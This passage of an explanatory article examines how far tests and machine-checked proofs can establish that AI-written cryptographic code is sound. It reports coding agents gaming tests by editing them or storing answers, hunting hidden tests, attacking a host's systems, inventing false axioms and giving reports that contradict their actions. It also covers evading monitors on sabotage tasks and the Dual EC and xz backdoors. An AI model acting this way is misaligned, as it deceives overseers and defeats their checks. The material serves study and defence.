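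Models have since become much better at writing working code, but security has improved less. Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?* reports results on SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 200 tasks covering 77 types of vulnerability. In March 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, scored 62.6% for working code and 17.3% for secure code. Cursor, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored higher for working code (73.7%) but lower for secure code (13.4%).

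Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, concludes that more than 80% of AI-generated code introduces vulnerabilities. That figure appears to count programs that didn't work at all. If every secure program in the Codex result also worked, then

$$\frac{62.6 - 17.3}{62.6} \approx 72\%$$

of its working programs were insecure. This is still a very high share, but the tasks come from areas where vulnerabilities are likely, so it doesn't apply to all code. Some agents also raised their scores by copying fixes from the projects' version histories, and Endor Labs added a step to detect this.

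Another company, Veracode, tested models on much simpler tasks. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models completed a single function that could be written securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own scanner looked for known types of flaw. It found none in 55% of cases. The summer edition, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, reports an average of 56%, with GPT-5.5 at 68% and six of the 11 models between 50% and 53%. The scanner examines code without running it, so these figures don't show how much of the insecure code worked. Both companies' results also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

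*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 150 cryptographic programming tasks in Python. One version of each task encouraged an unsafe shortcut, one said nothing about security, and one spelled out good practice. Asking for secure code reduced some of the problems but did not reliably remove them. GPT-4o, an older AI model, judged the results. Experts agreed with about 86% of the judgments they audited, so individual findings need some caution.

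Functional tests may miss one of the errors in that benchmark. Many encryption methods need a fresh starting value for every message, but a program may use the same one each time. Decryption still recovers every message correctly, so a test that encrypts and then decrypts a message passes, but an eavesdropper may be able to tell when two messages are the same. A tester can catch this mistake by encrypting one message twice and checking that the two results differ.

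## What if the code is written to pass the tests, or the flaw is planted?

The insecure code in these benchmarks was unintentional, as were nearly all the bugs that survived in human-written libraries. The calculations of what passing tests can prove depend on this, because they assume the errors are unrelated to the tests. That assumption fails if an agent writes code to satisfy the tests instead of the specification, or if somebody plants a flaw knowing which tests will be run.

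### Passing the tests without doing the task

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic scorer (often a set of tests) marks the result, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this reinforces cheating whenever cheating scores well. Researchers call such cheating *reward hacking*.

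Cheating on tests is hard to measure because code written only to pass them and code that works both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured it with tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. It took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, if a function should return 4 when given 2, a test might require 5. The agents had instructions to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so every pass broke the instructions and the pass rate was also the cheating rate.

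In one version of the benchmark, one test in each task had a wrong answer. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short programming-contest problems. In another version, two tests contradicted each other. On the SWE-bench tasks in that version, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3, an older OpenAI model, 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

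These figures come from tasks with no honest way to pass, which are unusual in ordinary work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives rates for tasks that an agent could attempt honestly. On HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, in about 30% of runs, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could see all the scoring code, although those tasks may also have been harder.

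The model's cheating was not due to a misunderstanding of what its users wanted. After the model planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

Later models still cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rogero quotes the report's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model it had run on the same setup, so it did not treat the results as a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

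Rogero also cites a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up a known fix. This is a different kind of cheating, since the copied fix may well be correct. But a high score earned this way is no reason to trust the agent with a new standard, which has no published solution yet.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports much lower rates, but for a narrower behavior. An older Claude model checked samples of the training episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In one large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for such cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. On environments that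 several recent models shared, the checker flagged them in 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

The success rate therefore seems to be low in large part because the training environments have defences. An overseer who gives such an agent a folder containing the expected answers lacks those defences. Anthropic also warns that whether an attempt counts as bad behaviour often depends on context, and that models trained on different environments are hard to compare.

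Overseers who rely on an agent's written report may also be misled. In the environments that the models shared, the checker found that Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted its actions in 0.18% of episodes, or about one in 550, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6. The checker flagged only clear-cut cases.

### Do clearer instructions help?

Several experimenters changed the instructions and measured the cheating again. METR added different requests to one RE-Bench task and ran o3 20 times with each. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, later tried other wordings on a similar task. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's evaluations, gives figures for cheating on impossible coding problems with and without a prompt against it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports what happened when the prompt said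 that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Experiment | Model | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, contest problems | GPT-5 | Stricter prompt | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, contest problems | o3 | Stricter prompt | over 85% | 33% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | Stricter prompt | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | Stricter prompt | 55% | 50% |
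| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | Option to stop and call a human | 54% | 9% |
| Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | o3 | Option to stop and call a human | 49% | 12% |
| METR | o3 | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| BlueDot | o3 | Threat of disqualification | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt against cheating | 45% | 37.5% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | Prompt against cheating | 37.5% | 20% |
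| peralice | Claude Fable 5.1 | Told that behaviour is being measured | 57% | 53% |
| peralice | Claude Fable 5.2 | Told that behaviour is being measured | 34% | 7% |

Simply asking for honest work did little in METR's experiment. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, o3 cheated in 95% of runs. That was higher than the rate with no request, but with 20 runs per condition, the difference could easily be chance. The BlueDot participant also found that clearer rules made no difference until they included a threat.

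On realistic tasks, Zhong and colleagues' most useful change was telling the agent that it could stop and flag the task for a human if it found an error. This greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI models and lowered performance on the original tasks only slightly, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. An agent implementing ML-DSA could have the same option when a test vector disagrees with the standard. Published tests do contain mistakes, and an agent that quietly fits its code to a wrong answer hides a problem that its overseer needs to know about.

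peralice calls the Fable 5.2 result very tentative, as it comes from a few days' work and one deliberately tempting task. If it holds up, it complicates all such measurements, because a model that behaves better when it knows about a test may cheat more in ordinary use than its measured rate suggests. peralice also found cases in which Fable 5.2 described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. The descriptions were plausible enough that peralice at first took the automatic grader to be at fault.

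### Do hidden tests help?

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero. This was expected, because an agent is unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer a test requires without seeing the test. Hiding the tests also made agents perform worse on the original, unaltered tasks. Read-only access restored their performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised the tested inputs.

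A second use of hidden tests is to check code after the agent has finished with the visible ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features without adding new requirements. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

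$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they ran. Their results on the hidden tests were very different, and the gap between the two grew with the size of the program. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none eliminated the gap.

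In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected results for the visible test programs and looked them up. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the agent kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler. An overseer who asks for several programs and picks the one with the best test results would make the same mistake.

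Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which is too broad, because they found that deliberate cheating was rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of cheating in code, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show reward hacking. The distinction matters when judging the model, but less when deciding whether to ship the program, because the hidden tests have shown that the program is broken either way.

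When Zhao and colleagues showed the agent additional tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler.

Hidden tests also have to stay hidden. If an overseer runs them after each attempt and reports the failures, the agent gradually learns what they contain. On ImpossibleBench, where the agents could already see the tests, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average and cheating from 33% to 38%. Some agents also search for hidden tests. According to Rogero, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a task's hidden test suite through its intermediate submissions. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

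A second model can check the record of the agent's work for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' study, such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where an overseer would need the help more.

### A weakness in the standard itself

The cheating in these studies was mostly crude, and trying a few new inputs or reading the code would expose it. People who plant flaws take more care. The clearest example in cryptography is Dual EC DRBG, which turns a short random seed into a long series of unpredictable numbers that programs use for keys and other secrets. NIST published it as a standard in 2006, and two other standards bodies, ANSI and ISO, also adopted it.

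Cryptographers objected almost at once. The method was much slower than the alternatives, and its output was slightly less random. It also depended on fixed constants, with no explanation in the standard of how they were chosen. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's later output.

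In 2013, news reports based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had created the method with such a back door. NIST then advised against using the method and withdrew it in 2014. By then it had been in the standard for about eight years, including more than six after the public warning.

Tests could not have found this weakness because it was in the standard itself. A program that gave the right answer to every test vector was following the flawed standard correctly. Two independent implementations would have agreed with each other, and a proof that the code followed the standard would have confirmed that it included the weakness. People found the problem by studying the design and asking who could have chosen the constants.

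In a later case, an ordinary known-answer test could have helped. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in its firewalls that could let an attacker decrypt private connections. Outside researchers traced this to altered constants in Juniper's own version of the Dual EC generator. The altered software had been in use for about three years. Changing the constants changes the generator's output for a given seed, so the output would have stopped matching answers recorded before the alteration.

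### The xz-utils backdoor

xz-utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began working on the project in 2021 and later became one of its maintainers. A release in February 2024 contained a backdoor that, on some systems, would have let its creator run commands remotely without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, made the backdoor public on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other kinds of Linux, but few systems in everyday use. Freund had been measuring the speed of a database and noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

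No compression test had failed, but a memory-checking tool had reported errors. The people who saw the errors thought they came from an honest mistake, so a Fedora developer worked on a fix with the project's maintainer, Jia Tan, who had planted the flaw.

The backdoor's discovery owed a lot to luck, but it suggests that testers should record a program's running time and memory use as well as its answers. An unexplained delay also led Park and colleagues to an accidental fault in their cryptographic card.

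### Flawed patches sent to Linux reviewers

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether reviewers would notice deliberate flaws. In August 2020, they used assumed names to send a handful of small changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In their paper, which a security conference accepted for 2021, they argued that a malicious contributor could get flaws past the reviewers. They said they had made sure that none of their own flaws entered the kernel.

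The experiment became a scandal in April 2021, when another member of the same research group submitted changes that a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, took to be a continuation of it. He banned the university from contributing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers re-examined more than 400 of the university's past contributions and found that the great majority were sound.

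The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board concluded that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid change in the experiment, which hardly fits the paper's argument. The experiment included too few changes to give a meaningful detection rate. Reviewers judged the changes mainly by reading them, so the episode provides little evidence about testing. It does show that a loss of trust can create a lot of work, since developers rechecked hundreds of honest contributions to look for a few bad ones.

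### Has an AI agent planted a flaw?

There appears to be no public case of a deployed AI agent deliberately planting a flaw in cryptographic code. Rogero's review describes many incidents of cheating and several attacks on other companies' systems, but no such case. Anthropic reports that when it monitored its internal use of Fable 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around restrictions to finish a task, but no openly malicious acts.

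The absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because a planted flaw can be identical to an honest error. If an agent had left out a check on purpose, whoever found the gap would probably have assumed it was a mistake. Laboratories also test whether models can complete a hidden side task, such as inserting a flaw, without a monitor noticing. In some of these tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 better at evading detection than any other model it compared.

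### Why known tests say less about an author who knows them

Suppose a faulty program gives wrong outputs on a set of inputs $E$, and the tester uses a set of $n$ inputs $T$. The tests miss the fault if the two sets have no input in common. If the tester draws $T$ at random and the program fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the probability of missing it is

$$P(E \cap T = \varnothing) = (1-p)^n$$

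which shrinks as the tester adds tests. But if the author knows $T$ and makes sure that $E$ avoids it, the probability is 1, however large $n$ is.

The effect on an overseer's beliefs can be surprising. Imagine that before testing, there is a 10% chance that a program contains an honest error and a 1% chance that it contains a planted flaw. The tests let through 5% of programs with honest errors and every program with a planted flaw. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others:

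| Program | Chance before testing | Chance of passing | Chance after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Honest error | 10% | 5% | 0.55% |
| Planted flaw | 1% | 100% | 1.1% |

A program that passes the tests is about 18 times less likely to contain an honest error but slightly more likely to contain a planted flaw, because the tests have removed many of the other faulty programs. A planted flaw was a tenth as likely as an honest error before testing and is twice as likely afterward. More tests from the same published list would reduce only the risk of honest errors.

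Real saboteurs are less successful than this calculation assumes. The xz backdoor, for example, slowed down logins and set off a memory checker. Published tests also limit what a saboteur can do, because the program has to behave correctly on everything they cover. If a suite had a separate negative test for every rule in the ML-DSA standard, a saboteur couldn't simply delete one of the checks without failing a test. Published tests therefore still have some value against sabotage, but the number passed doesn't show how much.

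Agents that game tests fall in between. An agent that stores the visible answers knows $T$, as a saboteur does, but doesn't try to make its program right or wrong on other inputs. The program therefore fails on a large share of them and is much easier to catch than a saboteur's.

### What helps, and against which problem

The natural defence against a program that is right only on the published tests is to test it on new inputs. A compiler that looks up stored answers fails on the first new program it receives. NIST's server already generates new cases for every session. The tester has to choose the inputs after the agent has finished the code, or at least keep them where the agent can't read them.

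Fresh random inputs are much less effective against a planted flaw, because a saboteur can make it affect very few inputs. The method for generating the inputs may also be public, even if the inputs are secret. For example, Celi's published documents state that NIST's ML-DSA tests leave out signatures of the wrong length, so anyone can see that they won't check how a verifier handles such signatures. A tester worried about sabotage should therefore vary the kinds of test as well as the input values, and keep some of the kinds private.

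Having someone else write the tests guards against an agent building the same misreading into both its program and its expected answers. It also stops a dishonest author from weakening the tests or explaining away their failures, as Jia Tan was in a position to do. The outside tester needs to control the whole process, including the code that runs the tests and the report of the results. Independent tests would not have helped with Dual EC, because anyone writing them from the standard would have copied its weakness into the expected answers. They also help less if their author is a similar AI model, which may misread the same passage.

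*Reproducible builds* help detect tampering that happens after testing and review. People read source code, but computers run the program compiled from it, and somebody could alter that program without changing the source. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, byte for byte, so several people can compile it separately and compare the results. If the laptop manufacturer publishes the source of its signature verifier and the build is reproducible, a customer can check that the verifier on the laptop came from that source.

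This check assumes that the source is sound. People who compiled the official xz release would all have got the same backdoored program. To catch the backdoor, they would also have had to compare the release files with the project's public record of changes.

It is harder to hide something from a reader in a small program with a fixed structure. If a verifier follows the steps of the standard's pseudocode in the same order, with the same names, unexplained additions and missing checks are easier to spot. Similarly, many designers now derive constants from a simple public rule, so that nobody has to trust whoever picked them. Requiring this addresses the objection to Dual EC, which none of the other measures does.

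Someone still has to read the code. In Park and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers always found the flaws planted in a signature verifier but usually missed those planted in the circuits that protected keys. A fixed structure can also reduce speed.

Cryptographers have also developed a theory of testing subverted implementations. They have proved that for some of them, no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the altered program from an unaltered one.

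A machine-checked proof that a verifier accepts exactly the signatures the standard allows covers every input, so an author who knows the tests can't hide a flaw in the inputs they miss. Brumley and colleagues argued for formally verifying libraries such as OpenSSL partly because shared projects might contain deliberately incorrect code. The author can even be the person or agent under suspicion, as long as someone else chooses the statement to prove and runs the checker. But the proof covers only that statement. It would not fix a weak standard, and a signer that leaked its key through timing could still satisfy a statement about outputs alone.

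## Can machine-checked proofs replace trust in tests?

Somebody has to choose the statement that a proof establishes, and a badly chosen statement can be true of a broken program. OpenSSL's squaring bug lay in the kind of code where this is easy to see. A library usually has one routine for multiplying two large numbers and a faster one for squaring a single number. Squaring $x$ must give the same result as multiplying $x$ by itself:

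$$\mathrm{sqr}(x) = \mathrm{mul}(x, x)$$

A test runs both routines on one value of $x$ and compares the results. A proof has to cover every value, so it is based on the steps of the routines.

### From one input to all of them

Let $W = 2^{64}$, and suppose $x$ fills two 64-bit words, so that $x = a + bW$. Then

$$x^2 = a^2 + 2abW + b^2W^2$$

The multiplication routine computes $ab$ and $ba$ separately, while the squaring routine saves time by computing $ab$ once and doubling it. The product of two words always fits in two words, but its double may not. If the code keeps only two words for $2ab$, a proof of the identity needs the step $2ab < 2^{128}$, which is false whenever $ab$ is $2^{127}$ or more. The checker rejects that step, which points to the missing carry.

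Random testing would catch this error quickly, because it affects about 15% of inputs. But the checker would reject the step even if it failed on only one input in $2^{128}$.

The identity is still a weak statement. It holds if both routines lose the same carry, or if both return zero for every number. A better statement ties the squaring routine to ordinary arithmetic. If $\mathrm{val}(x)$ is the whole number that a row of words represents, the routine should satisfy

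$$\mathrm{val}(\mathrm{sqr}(x)) = \mathrm{val}(x)^2$$

Anyone relying on the proof has to trust the statement it proves, the checker, and the model that defines what each instruction of the machine or programming language does, but not whoever wrote the proof.

Most such statements also have a *precondition*, a limit on the inputs they cover. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* gives a simplified routine from ML-KEM that finds the remainder when $x$ is divided by 3,329, without doing a division:

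$$r = x - \left\lfloor \frac{1{,}290{,}168\,x}{2^{32}} \right\rfloor \times 3{,}329$$

The theorem covers every $x$ below 6,658. The formula works up to 2,173,835, but for the next number it gives −1 instead of 3,328. Any routine that calls this one therefore needs its own proof that it passes a small enough number. If the proof doesn't cover the caller, the size of that number goes unchecked.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

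Writing good statements takes expert time. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, avoided most of that work by reusing existing fuzzing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service needs a *harness* for each library, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some of the library's functions. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned a harness into a mathematical statement to prove. They compiled the harness and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors, with extra checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory. Software then combined this program with formal models of RISC-V and Linux to produce the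 statement that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, however the modelled operating system responds and lays out memory. Claude wrote the proof in the language Rocq, whose checker accepted or rejected it.

There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs below that limit, so no fuzzer could try more than a negligible fraction of them.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. An agent could cheat by rewriting the library so that it does almost nothing and can't crash. To discourage this, the developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for audit. The proof for a patched library doesn't cover copies people had already installed.

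The work covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some of them appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in the libexpat library among the bugs. It reports about 180 million lines of proof, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It also reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, which is a much stronger claim than the absence of crashes.

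For comparison, experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took two person-years to build. Claude's proofs replace most of that labour with computing, but Lim and colleagues say the token cost of generating proofs still has to come down. The models also cover only programs that run a single thread on RISC-V, while most laptops and phones use other processors. That restriction may not last, since *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the usual processor type in PCs. Zellic sells security audits, so this is a vendor's account of its own work.

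A more basic limitation is that code can be wrong without ever crashing, like the one-line signature verifier that accepts everything. Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for example that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and a proof about such a harness covers the extra check too.

### A correct proof about too little

Lim and colleagues, who have long experience with fuzzing, object that a harness was never meant to describe everything a library should do. It usually makes one fixed series of calls, and the proof covers only that series.

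They illustrate this with a small made-up library. Its users open a block of data, read from it in pieces and close it. The read function should limit each request to the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the total size of the block as the limit. The fuzzing harness opens the block, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. On a first read, the whole block remains, so the mistake makes no difference and the no-crash statement is true for every input up to 64 MB.

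Suppose a program opens a 64-byte block and reads 40 bytes twice. The second request should return the last 24 bytes. Instead, the library checks that 40 is less than 64 and copies 40 bytes, including 16 from memory outside the block. Heartbleed was the same type of error. The researchers have not reported this flaw in any of the 123 real libraries, but the same gap could hide such a flaw there.

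They then measured how much of each real library its harness uses. Of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public, they took 29 and counted the share of the library's functions that appear in the harness. They also had AI agents write broader harnesses, which turn the input bytes into an arbitrary series of permitted calls:

| Library | Functions in the fuzzing harness | Functions in the new harness |
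|---|---|---|
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% |
| zstd | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| Average of all 29 | 22.1% | 89.3% |

Lim and colleagues left out three libraries, including the two cryptographic ones, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Both have more than 2,000 public functions, and the researchers thought a harness for that many would be too long for anyone to review properly.

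To write a broad harness, the agents first extract the library's rules of use from its code and documentation. In the made-up library, for example, a program may read a block only while the block is open. The harness skips any call that would break a rule, so any crash comes from a bug in the library.

Such a harness can still be too narrow. The example in *Pre-QED* requests at most 63 bytes at a time, although its own rules permit 64, and it never opens a block longer than 255 bytes. It also never has two blocks open at once, although the researchers elsewhere treat doing so as legitimate. A proof about this harness would expose the flaw with two reads, but contrary to what the researchers say, it would not cover every legitimate user of the library.

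Nobody has yet proved the broad harnesses safe. A proof about one fixed series of calls can follow the program from start to finish, but a proof about any number of calls in any order needs an *invariant*, a fact that is true at the start and that every call preserves. For the made-up library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the block, and the faulty read function breaks it. Proofs about real libraries need much more complicated invariants, and Lim and colleagues published their harnesses partly as a challenge to people who build proof agents. The harnesses are already useful for ordinary testing, since fuzzing the libraries with them revealed new bugs.

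### Proofs that dodge the obligation

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) let AI write part of the specification as well as the proof, and discovered how an agent can cheat. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes how they applied their system, CryptoProver, to curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses.

People supplied a *contract* for each public function, stating what the function requires and guarantees. They also supplied a library of trusted definitions, arithmetic facts and *axioms*, which are statements the checker accepts without proof. An agent running Claude Fable 5 had to fill in everything between the two without changing the library's executable code. The work took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in recorded model charges. A fresh installation of the checker, Verus, then confirmed 2,031 checks with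 no errors.

The library's developers needed three people and five months for their own verification. That comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the developers presumably spent much of their time deciding what to prove and assembling the trusted definitions, and the agent was given both. The researchers blocked the agent from reading the earlier proof, even in the project's version history, but the proof may have been in the model's training data.

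Their second library, the RustCrypto project's implementation of the ChaCha20 encryption method, had no earlier proof to copy. The agent proved that the code follows a specification that people had written from the published standard. The proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions, which use instructions that process several numbers at once and are probably what most laptops run.

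The researchers removed the arguments from the developers' finished proof of curve25519-dalek, leaving 1,178 gaps for an earlier version of CryptoProver to fill. They told the agent not to add axioms or break other parts of the proof, but these rules were only in the prompt. After 451 rounds and $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the checks. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, ten of them false, and that another five broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

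A false axiom can make anything provable. Suppose an agent adds the axiom that $r$ is the remainder of $x$ divided by 3,329, but forgets to require that $r$ came from the routine that computes it. The axiom then applies to every $r$. Setting $r$ to 0 and then to 1 for the same $x$ gives $0 = 1$, which lets the agent "prove" that any program is correct.

Software already enforced one rule, the ban on changing the statement being proved, and that rule held in all 451 rounds. The researchers therefore turned the other rules into automatic checks, which they call gates. The eight current gates reject a round if, for example, the agent adds an axiom, weakens a specification, breaks another module, edits the checking tools or looks up the old proof. After each round, the controlling program reruns Verus instead of relying on the agent's claim of success.

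In new sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 false axioms for a total of $45, so the proofs were not too hard for it. All the faked proofs that the researchers could trace came from long sessions, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. CryptoProver now starts new sessions often for this reason.

Like the protections against reward hacking in training, each gate blocks only a trick that somebody has already seen or thought of. But a proof is easier to oversee than a test suite. If the public contracts and the list of axioms haven't changed, and a clean copy of the checker accepts the whole library, the overseer has few other places to look for a trick.

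### Checking Microsoft's code against the standard

A contract for an elliptic-curve library can draw on well-known mathematics, but a contract for ML-KEM or SHA-3 has to come from a standard written mostly in prose and pseudocode. The SymCrypt researchers, who work mainly at Microsoft, rewrote the standards in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and followed the originals line by line where they could. For example, they kept loops even where Lean has a neater alternative, so that a reviewer can compare the two texts side by side.

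The tools Charon and Aeneas translate SymCrypt's Rust code into Lean. AI agents then prove that the translated code does what the Lean version of the standard requires. The proofs cover 16,700 lines of Rust and take 237,000 lines of Lean, about 14 per line of Rust. They show that the code gives the right results on every permitted input and never *panics*, which is Rust's way of stopping when something goes wrong.

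The agents made the work much faster. Early in the project, verifying one layer of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, formalising, writing and verifying another whole algorithm took an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review. The tools also improved during that time, so the agents account for only part of the speedup.

The proofs found minor flaws in code that Microsoft had already deployed. Differential testing, which compares the outputs of different implementations, independently found one of these flaws, a bug in SHA-3's output.

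The project also uses tests to check the Lean version of the standard. If an agent misreads the standard and makes the same mistake in the Lean text and the Rust code, the proof succeeds even though the code is wrong. The Lean version can be run, though slowly, so the researchers check it against the official known-answer vectors. They also write it without looking at the Rust code, and prove that it has properties it should have, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A misreading would end up in a finished theorem only if all of these checks and the human review missed it.

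Test vectors have the same gaps here as elsewhere. If the Lean version of ML-DSA lacked the size check on the numbers in $z$, they would probably not reveal it. A reviewer comparing the Lean version with the standard line by line would be much more likely to notice.

### Proving that messages stay secret

A program can follow its standard exactly and still be insecure if the standard is weak, as with Dual EC. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. These proofs also cover security properties. One is that an attacker who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

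The proofs apply to the machine code that ARM processors run, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million.) People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor. That is far less than 6.5 million, but still more than most overseers could check.

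A proof of this kind can in principle expose a weakness in a protocol instead of copying it, but it would not have exposed Dual EC, because that weakness was in a random-number generator. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the Signal proofs leave out key generation, side channels, group chats and the phone apps, and that they found no new flaws in the parts they covered. Signal is carefully designed and much studied, so this doesn't suggest that proofs would find no flaws in code an agent has just written.

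### What proofs found in Rust's standard library

Rust's standard library, which almost every Rust program uses, provides the most evidence on what happens when people try to prove well-tested code correct. Rust's compiler normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can mark code as *unsafe* and take over that responsibility. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and another 3,000 that use unsafe code internally. The library's developers had relied on careful reasoning and tests to keep these functions correct.

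In November 2024, Amazon and the Rust Foundation began offering rewards for proofs that parts of Rust's standard library are free of *undefined behaviour*, the class of errors that includes reading outside a buffer. Writing the proofs by hand was slow. In *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*, Le Blanc and Lam (2025) found that contributors had written contracts for only 4% of the relevant functions in the library's core. After 16 months, volunteers and Amazon staff had written 725 harnesses for Kani, the main tool.

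Amazon's team then automated the job. Their program generates a harness that calls a function with symbols standing for every possible input, much as Mouha used KLEE on hash functions, and Kani looks for an input that causes an error. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and 11,970 of them passed:

| Type of function | Verified automatically |
|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | 806 |
| Safe, but using unsafe code internally | 970 |
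| Other safe functions | 10,194 |

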